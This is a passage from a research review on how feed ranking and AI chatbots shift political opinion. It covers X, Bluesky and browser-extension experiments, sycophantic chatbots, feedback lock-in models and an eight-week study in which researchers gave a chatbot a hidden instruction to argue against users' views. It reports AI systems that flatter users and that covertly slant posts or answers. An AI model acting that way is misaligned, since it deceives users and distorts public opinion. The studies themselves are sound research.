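The first part of this explanation has good support. Among people who had been using the chronological feed and who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who turned ranking on were following at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The increase was mostly in following conservative activists. The researchers found no comparable increase for liberal accounts, and turning ranking off did not lead people to unfollow conservative accounts.

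To test whether the newly followed accounts changed what people would see, the researchers also compared participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who no longer used them. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had turned ranking on than in those of people who had kept it off. There was no such difference before the experiment. Since ranking plays no part in a chronological feed, the extra posts must have come from changes in the accounts people followed.

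The study doesn't show that those accounts kept people's opinions from changing back. No participant had ranking turned on and then off again during the study. The people who turned it off had built up their lists of accounts before the study began, and nobody knows which of those accounts they had first found through For You.

Opinions might also last without reinforcement from the feed. Someone who has accepted an argument against the investigations has no particular reason to abandon it when the posts stop. Persuasion usually fades, and chatbots' effects fell by more than half within a month, but seven weeks may be too short for the effects of years of exposure to wear off. To separate the two explanations, researchers could turn ranking on for a few weeks, turn it off, and then ask a random half of the participants to unfollow the accounts they had added. If the follows sustain the opinions,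 only that half should move back toward their earlier views.

The new follows are also too few to easily explain the original shift. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while the share without a positive view of Zelensky rose by 7.4 points. People who already followed conservative accounts could have followed more of them, but many participants probably changed their views because of posts the ranked feed showed them directly. This is compatible with the researchers' explanation, since they use the follows only to explain why there was no reversal.

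Another possibility is that the two groups differed from the start. People who had been using the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. When Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the results held. But choosing the chronological feed takes some effort, and people who want that much control over what they read may respond differently when they lose it. Adjusting for age and education can't remove that difference.

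### Moving hostile posts up or down

Browser extensions let researchers single out a particular kind of message, which neither Meta's experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues' did. The extensions can score each post as it arrives and change its position in the feed without the platform's help.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

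People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect at 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing more hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often they liked or reposted what they saw.

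Here the effect ran in both directions, unlike in Gauthier and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies measured different outcomes. Someone's feelings about the other party could depend on what they have read lately, while their opinion about the war in Ukraine may persist after their reading changes. The experiment lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether the warmer feelings would have lasted.

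Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects also occur over a longer period and on other platforms. They invited researchers to submit ranking systems, chose three of the submissions and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied these systems to participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The final sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 whose feeds did not change.

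The five systems worked as follows:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
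- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the systems reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer towards opponents and partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a change of that size would undo about two and a half years of growth. The effect is tiny, but this comparison makes it sound substantial because national polarization changes so slowly.

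Two of the systems had statistically significant effects individually. Moving constructive posts up and hostile posts down reduced polarization by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. The estimates for the other three systems were also reductions. Adding news did not improve people's knowledge of the news, so better knowledge of current events apparently does not explain why their feelings warmed.

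This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. The result was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The researchers also excluded anyone who removed the extension within a week, which could bias the comparison if some feeds drove people away, although they found no sign that dropout differed between groups. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports that answers to single survey questions placed in people's feeds showed no effects.

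However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Participants therefore still saw plenty of unaltered posts, which would shrink the measured effect. The result also has the same direction and roughly the same size as Piccardi and colleagues', which is a better reason to believe it than its p-value.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms when their feeds were changed, mainly under "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes", which both brought in posts from accounts they had not chosen. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, so X's existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

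### A feed that the researchers built

Researchers can avoid having a platform change its feed during a study by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking systems. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a Bluesky experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature*. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a feed designed to limit the influence of people who post very often or very aggressively.

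Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. People with the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts.

Engagement ranking made no significant difference to what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. Perhaps people can notice a hostile atmosphere without joining in, or eight weeks is too short for a change in perceived norms to affect behaviour. Bluesky's users lean left, and people who chose to join a small alternative network may react differently from users of Facebook or X.

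The third feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did. In Stray and colleagues' study, by contrast, users had slightly worse experiences. One difference is that the third feed mainly limited a few extreme users, while the two least popular systems in their study inserted material from strangers.

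### YouTube recommendations

Experiments on recommended videos have mostly found little effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested YouTube recommendations that keep viewers within one political point of view and found that brief exposure did little to polarize them.

Stray and colleagues group this work with experiments on simulated platforms, whose inconclusive results may not carry over to ordinary use. Simulations let researchers closely control what people can watch, which is hard to do on a live platform. But a short test can't reproduce the process Gauthier and colleagues propose, in which people follow new accounts over several weeks and then keep seeing posts from them. The YouTube result is good evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations quickly radicalise viewers, but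 it is much weaker evidence about how subscriptions affect them over several years.

### Framing, or something else?

Most of these experiments changed something other than framing, although they are often cited as evidence about how feeds frame the news. Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed changed the sources, the amount of politics and the tone at the same time. "Add News" changed the sources and probably the topics.

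The experiments with hostile posts come closer to testing framing, because the researchers selected posts partly by how they presented political opponents. A post about a budget vote that calls the other party traitors has a different frame from one that explains the disagreement. But moving the first post down may leave the reader with no posts about the budget, which changes the topics they see as well as the framing. The researchers also mainly measured how people felt about the other party, not how they understood issues such as the budget.

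Gauthier and colleagues' three main outcomes fit different parts of the theory. If people prioritize immigration and crime more because they keep seeing posts about them, that is agenda-setting. A lower opinion of Zelensky could come from new claims about him, from a change in which of his qualities seem important, or from knowing that one's own side dislikes him.

The question about the Trump investigations comes closest to measuring framing. Participants could describe the investigations as contrary to the rule of law, as undermining democracy, as an attempt to stop Trump's campaign or as an attack on people like themselves. These are interpretations of events that most respondents already knew about, and people who had turned ranking on were more likely to accept them. The ranked feed also contained fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists, who have more reason to present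 an investigation as an attack. But the researchers measured the politics of posts and accounts, not how posts described the investigations, so the link between the feed's framing and participants' interpretations is an inference.

A browser extension like Piccardi and colleagues' could test the effect of framing. A language model could find posts that report the same event with the same main facts and label each one's frame. The extension would then rank posts that frame a rally as a free speech issue first for one group, and posts that frame it as a public order issue first for another, while keeping the number of posts about the rally equal. None of the experiments here did this. They are good evidence that a feed's selection of posts can change some attitudes, but they don't show how much of that change is due to framing.

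### Why the results differ

The table lists the main field experiments. Each length is for either the whole study or the average participant, and a degree is one point on the feeling thermometer.

| Study | Platform and year | Length | What changed | Result for attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Ranked feed to chronological | No detectable effect |
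| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Ranking turned on | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Ranking turned off | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | 10 days | Hostile partisan posts moved up or down | About 2 degrees colder or warmer to the other party |
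| Northwestern University | Bluesky, 2024 | 8 weeks | Engagement ranking compared with chronological | Network seemed more hostile |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | 6 months | Five rankings meant to reduce division | 0.027 SD less affective polarization |

Whether a study turned ranking on or off explains part of the pattern. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning it off for established X users had no detectable effect on their opinions, as in Meta's experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but turning it on did change opinions. The Meta experiments therefore show that a few months without ranking does not undo its influence, but they do not show that ranking had no influence.

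But direction can't be the whole explanation, because feelings changed in two other studies that also altered established users' feeds. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw. Stray and colleagues mainly promoted or inserted constructive posts and news, and only one of their five systems moved hostile posts down. Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by who had shared them rather than by their content, and their large change to the feed reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. If feelings about opponents depend more on the content of posts than on who shares them, a feed can lose a third of its posts from like-minded sources without changing those feelings much.

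X is also more political than Facebook. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The two teams used different software to label posts, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold gap. A change in ranking on X therefore affects far more political material.

Results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Partisanship forms over many years and rarely changes in seven weeks, whereas few people have settled views on a new criminal investigation. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which even large changes to the feed did not affect broad measures such as well-being. The study's researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. The Bluesky results fit this advice, since users noticed a more hostile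 network. But Nyhan and colleagues asked about a current event, the alleged misconduct in the 2020 election, and found no effect, so the choice of questions can't explain every null result.

The studies disagree partly because they could detect effects of different sizes. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning ranking on did not affect partisanship or affective polarization, but their margin of error was nearly 0.04 SD, so they could easily have missed an effect the size of the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues reported. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other on polarization. Nyhan and colleagues could have detected an effect of that size, so their result more likely differs from Stray and colleagues' because the two teams changed different things.

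The effect of timing is harder to assess, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Most voters had made up their minds by the last weeks of the 2020 campaign, so a feed may have been unlikely to change their views. The summer of 2023 was quieter. But Piccardi and colleagues found their effect during another presidential campaign, so feeds can have an effect even then.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested the feed that X ran in 2023, a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump. Their estimate may be too high or too low for the current feed, and only a new experiment could show which.

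## How individual shifts add up, spread or cancel

Experiments on chatbots and feeds mostly report the average shift in participants' beliefs. That average can miss changes in what a population believes. People on opposite sides may move further apart while the average stays the same, and participants may pass a new view on to people who never used the system. A change in belief is collective when it alters the centre or spread of opinion across a population, or what people think others believe.

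Suppose half a town rates a proposed driving charge at 40 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 60. Everyone then uses a chatbot, which could influence them in three ways.

| Chatbot's influence | First half | Second half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Pushes everyone up by 1 point | 41 | 61 | 51 | 20 |
| Draws everyone a tenth of the way towards 60 | 42 | 60 | 51 | 18 |
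| Mirrors each user, who moves 1 point further out | 39 | 61 | 50 | 22 |

If a chatbot shifts everyone's views by the same amount in the same direction, the average moves but the variety of views isn't reduced. Views become less varied when the chatbot draws people towards one position, because those furthest away move most. This could happen if one model gave everybody much the same answer.

Mirroring widens the gap between the two halves but leaves the average at 50, so a pollster who published only averages would report no change. The shifts cancel because the halves are the same size. If 60% of the town had started at 60, mirroring would have moved the average slightly toward the majority, from 52 to 52.2. Audits have found that many real chatbots lean the same way politically and also adapt to the user, so they can exert both kinds of influence.

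### Why a shared slant does not average out

A large group's average judgment can be accurate even when its members judge badly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 10,000 residents hold opinions that differ from those they would form with full information, and these errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the standard error of the group's average is 10 / √10,000, or 0.1 point.

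Now suppose a chatbot shifts everyone by 1 point in the same direction. A resident would hardly notice, but the shift is ten times the chance error in the average. With a million residents, the chance error would fall to 0.01 point, while the shift would still be 1 point.

A small shift in everyone's opinion could decide a close vote. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 10 points, moving everyone 1 point in the same direction turns a 50–50 split into roughly 54–46. The same shift would change far fewer votes if opinions were polarised, with few people near the midpoint.

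People's errors were never fully independent, even before chatbots, because people share newspapers, parties and neighbours. A chatbot's slant may add to an existing shared error or offset it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, for example, a chatbot that argued the same way with everyone moved people towards the view of most economists.

Using several chatbots would restore some independence only if their slants differed. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) instructed nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. Models from different companies mostly slanted the posts in similar directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from much the same internet text.

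When asked directly about atheism, the models gave favourable answers, but their edits tended to move posts against it. Testing a model's stated opinions can therefore miss the slant in its edits. The study's scoring software may also have mistaken some upbeat prose for support, because when Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

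A platform can also create a shared slant with a single instruction. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" button, which users press to get background on a post from Grok, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported the author's side more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed Grok's guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives". They did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

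### Chatbot words in human speech

Vocabulary provides some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot can influence many people in the same way. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, including "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous". In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in unscripted podcast conversations, where speakers could not paste in a chatbot's text.

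In science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common than the researchers estimated it would have been without ChatGPT. They made this estimate by combining the trends of other words whose use had followed a similar path before the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

This natural experiment is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized one, so the researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

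People can pick up a word without adopting an opinion, and using a word like "mug" doesn't imply one. Researchers could use the same method to test politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants", and measure views on immigration afterwards.

Shared influence can also fade. By the end of the podcast data, "delve" had fallen to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. The decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer free model and the word became known as a sign of AI writing. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that reliance on the same models could standardise perspectives and reasoning as well as language. The vocabulary studies support this warning only for language.

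### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Sycophancy is the most obvious way for a chatbot to push people apart. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

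In one of these experiments, reported in a preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. Because the experiment compared two chatbots, some of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic one making people doubt themselves.

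If both people in a quarrel consulted a sycophantic chatbot, each might become more convinced that the other was to blame. Their average view of who was right might not change, but they would be further apart. This is an inference, because the experiment followed only one side of each conflict.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged their beliefs had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

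The researchers attribute the change in attitudes to a one-sided presentation of facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. If they are right, a developer could remove the validation without removing the main political effect.

The experiment in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* conflicts with this result. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to strengthen or weaken the views of 1,968 people on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that GPT-4 could strengthen views. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' election chatbots had little effect when they supported a person's preferred candidate.

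The studies may disagree because chatbots that argue for a user's view affect people differently from chatbots that flatter the user. But that explanation fits poorly with Rathje, Ye and colleagues' finding that facts, rather than validation, drove the change in attitudes. The choice of issues or measures may also matter. Whether a chatbot's agreement generally hardens political views will remain uncertain until researchers test both kinds of chatbot on the same issues with the same questions.

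Long conversations could have larger effects. *Playing with the dials of belief* argues that a model mirrors its user more as their shared history grows. In a simulation for *Technological folie à deux*, a chatbot talked with a program playing a worker who suspected that colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. Paranoia rose on both sides. The simulation shows how a chatbot and a user could reinforce each other's paranoia, but not how often this happens to people.

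### Chatbots compared with public deliberation

Most people who discuss politics with a chatbot have not asked it to flatter or persuade them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested chatbot use closer to this and compared the results with those of deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey the opinions of a representative sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts.

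The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, 65 in all, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction as the deliberative poll had. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. All six models had similar effects, which is further evidence that switching between chatbots may not cancel a shared influence.

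The chatbots did not bring people closer together, however. The table shows changes on scales from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | −0.13 | about +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The wider spread after the chatbot conversations is uncertain, because the difference from the travel group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The evidence is stronger that chatbots did not reproduce the narrowing seen in the polls.

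Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it. A simpler possibility is that deliberative polls, unlike chatbot conversations, bring together people who disagree.

On the political topics, participants' answers changed by an average of 0.94 points, counting moves in either direction. Some of these moves would have happened without the chatbot, and moves in opposite directions cancel in the average. A chatbot can therefore change many people's answers while changing average opinion much less.

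### Feedback between people and models

Models learn from people, and people then learn from models, so a small bias could grow as it passes between them. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one round of this process in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time.

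The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. A new group of people then judged hundreds of sets, giving their own answer each time before seeing the model's. They chose "sad" about 50% of the time before this exposure and 61% by the end. When people took the model's place, the bias did not grow.

The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias added, and it reproduced that bias exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every set sad. The random answers contained little else to learn, so the model could best predict them by always choosing the slightly more common one.

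A small image classifier is a poor guide to how a large language model would learn from people's opinions on contested issues, even though those opinions are inconsistent too. The experiment also stopped after one round, without retraining the model on the more biased answers, so it did not show that the bias would keep growing. In a separate task, an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate, so feedback can also spread improvements.

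*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of repeated exchanges between people and an AI system. People gather their own imperfect evidence about a question and tell the system what they believe. The system combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief. They therefore count the same evidence twice and become overconfident, and the system learns from these overconfident beliefs in the next round.

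The result depends on the number of users and on trust in both directions. The group locks in a false belief when

number of users × system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the system > 1

Here a trust of 1 means giving another's belief full weight, and 0 means ignoring it. With 100 users, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction. At 0.12, each round trip multiplies the recycled confidence by 1.44 (100 × 0.12 × 0.12), so it grows about 38-fold over ten trips. At 0.08, the multiplier is 0.64, so the recycled confidence fades and people's own evidence eventually leads them to the truth.

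Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so very low trust may not pass the threshold even with millions of users. The human–AI version of their model also leaves out conversations between people, fact-checking and anything the system learns from other sources. It shows that lock-in follows from certain assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions describe current chatbots.

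The team also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, which repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their views. On each of four topics, the copies' opinions converged near one extreme. Copies of one program may converge more easily than people would, especially when researchers tell them how far to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models, measuring the range of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Over the year studied, this range narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. By their main measure, the trend in this range turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test.

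These results are correlational, and other changes around the same dates could explain them. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The measures also capture which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them, and two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views.

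### How a slant spreads between people

Someone who never uses a chatbot can still read posts that one has edited. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled how this could affect a social network. In their model, a person's opinion is partly their starting view and partly the average of the opinions that other people's posts seem to express:

new opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in others' posts

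Here *s* is the person's stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Suppose average opinion starts at 50 and an AI editor moves the opinion in every post a tenth of the way towards 60. The first round of edits shifts the average post by 1 point. Readers absorb part of that shift and write posts of their own, which the AI then edits again. If everyone is equally stubborn and connected people influence each other equally, average opinion eventually settles at these levels:

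| Stubbornness (*s*) | Final average opinion | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.7 | 4.7 points |
| 0.3 | 51.9 | 1.9 points |
| 0.6 | 50.6 | 0.6 points |

The network amplifies the slant when people are easily influenced and dampens it when they are stubborn.

In a simulation based on the connections between about 80,000 Twitter users, 60% of them always used Gemma 3 to edit their posts about abortion. The long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the slant from a single round of edits. The connections and the estimated slant came from real data, but the users' starting opinions were random. The simulation also assumed that AI users accepted every edit and that nobody heard about abortion from outside the network.

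AI can also make one source look like many. A propaganda campaign is easy to recognise when many accounts post identical messages, but a language model can reword each copy. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, showed 1,200 people posts from campaigns that spread false claims about the 2020 US election and Covid-19. Each person saw identical copies, AI paraphrases or control posts.

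Compared with the control group, people who saw the paraphrases thought that more people agreed with the campaigns' broad claims, but they were not significantly more likely to believe those claims. The paraphrases and the identical copies did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment does not show that rewording helped. The main lesson is that repetition may change what people think others believe before it changes their own beliefs.

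The steps by which individual shifts might become collective rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Step | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different models slant posts in similar directions | Audit | Tsirtsis and colleagues |
| People adopt a chatbot's words | Experiment and natural experiment | Yakura and colleagues |
| Sycophantic chatbots make political views more extreme | Experiments, but another study found no strengthening | Rathje, Ye and colleagues |
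| Chatbots shift average opinion without narrowing its spread | Experiment compared with earlier polls | Hewitt and colleagues |
| A biased model makes its users more biased | Experiment | Glickman and Sharot |
| Paraphrased posts make a view seem more common | Experiment | Dash and colleagues |
| A network amplifies a shared slant | Mathematical model and simulation | Tsirtsis and colleagues |
| Repeated feedback locks in a belief | Mathematical model, simulation and correlation | Qiu and colleagues |

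The experiments support individual steps, while the evidence that a slant grows over many rounds comes mainly from models and simulations.

### When conversation cancels a frame

In Tsirtsis and colleagues' network, contact between people can only spread a slant, because nobody raises an objection or offers another way of seeing the issue. People in real conversations can do both. To test the effect of conversation, Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, gave participants articles that framed campaign finance reform either as a threat to free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Some participants then discussed the issue in small groups.

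Discussion removed the framing effect in groups that included readers of both frames, but not in groups where everyone had read the same frame. Conversation therefore helped when it exposed people to a competing frame, much as competing messages weaken framing effects in other experiments.

A shared slant is harder to correct than mirroring. If a whole town has read similar chatbot answers about the driving charge, neighbours who discuss it may all have the same considerations in mind. If each person's chatbot has reinforced a different view, they will bring competing frames to the conversation, and some of the effect may cancel.

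Conversation can cancel out individual shifts only if people keep talking to those who disagree with them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships and made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. The studies were about personal support, so it is still unknown whether people who use such chatbots also have fewer political conversations with friends and family.

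## Whether AI framing changes beliefs at population scale

A slant can spread through a population, or cancel out, only if enough people encounter it. Estimating a change in public opinion from a survey effect therefore also requires knowing the frame's reach, the share of people who encounter it in ordinary use. Most chatbot experiments can't measure reach because the researchers choose the topic and pay participants to discuss it. One recent field experiment measured reach and persuasion in the same people.

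### Eight weeks with a hidden goal

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could bring over a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used, and everyone used the new one for four weeks before the experiment began, so that it would feel familiar.

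The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- 1,422 people, the stealth group, had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people had the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also had the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

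The hidden instruction told the model to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, but only after a conversation had touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The model could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave the subject out if it didn't fit. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. They paid each participant $4 for every week in which that person held at least ten conversations.

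The table shows how far opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued for. The last row treats support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

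The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.025), but a two-sided test would have put it right at the usual threshold. The interval for the hypothetical vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weekly surveys, which asked only one question about basic income, showed no significant effect in any week and no clear sign that the effect grew. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that any effect was small than that an effect existed.

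### How much of the gap is due to reach

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the group to see a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. So they added an economics story to all participants' daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention.

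Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. The average effect on the whole group is this extra share multiplied by the average effect on the people it represents:

0.034 SD ≈ 0.51 × 0.068 SD

The figure on the left is the intent-to-treat effect, which Velez and colleagues divided by 0.51 to get 0.068. This division is valid only if the instruction changed opinions solely through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side. If the hedged mentions also moved people in that direction, the arguments had an effect smaller than 0.068.

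If the chatbot had managed to argue its case to everyone, with the same effect on each person, the average effect would have doubled to 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold difference between open conversation and stealth persuasion. The remaining factor of about five comes from a weaker effect on the people the chatbot did reach.

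One likely reason is that they received very little argument. In stealth conversations, the sentences naming basic income were an aside in an answer about something else and totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in open conversations.

Timing also affects the comparison. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a stealth argument could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is only suggestive, because people with a recent opening may differ from the rest. The researchers had also planned a survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If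 it had faded as chatbot effects did in the large British study, where roughly 40% remained after a month, it would have dropped to about 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect at the end of the eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether the effect was larger among people who heard more arguments. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. In the stealth group, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger. The researchers took this as a sign that the messages themselves were weak.

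The test was too imprecise to show much, though. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD, so one more conversation should have added only about 0.03 SD, which is no larger than the margin of error.

### When the slanted subject is the one under discussion

A pilot on the same service suggests that secrecy does not explain why the stealth arguments were weak. In July, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health, without volunteering any harms, and gave others a balanced one. Neither chatbot revealed its instructions, and the researchers paid people to discuss the subject. Opinions moved 0.17 SD towards the favourable side, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income.

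The effect had shrunk to 0.10 SD three weeks later and to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following five weeks. After nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not preregister the pilot's analysis, and a one-sided account differs from a balanced one in its facts as well as its emphasis. But the pilot is closer than the main experiment to what happens when someone asks about an issue and gets a slanted answer.

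### The limits of the experiment

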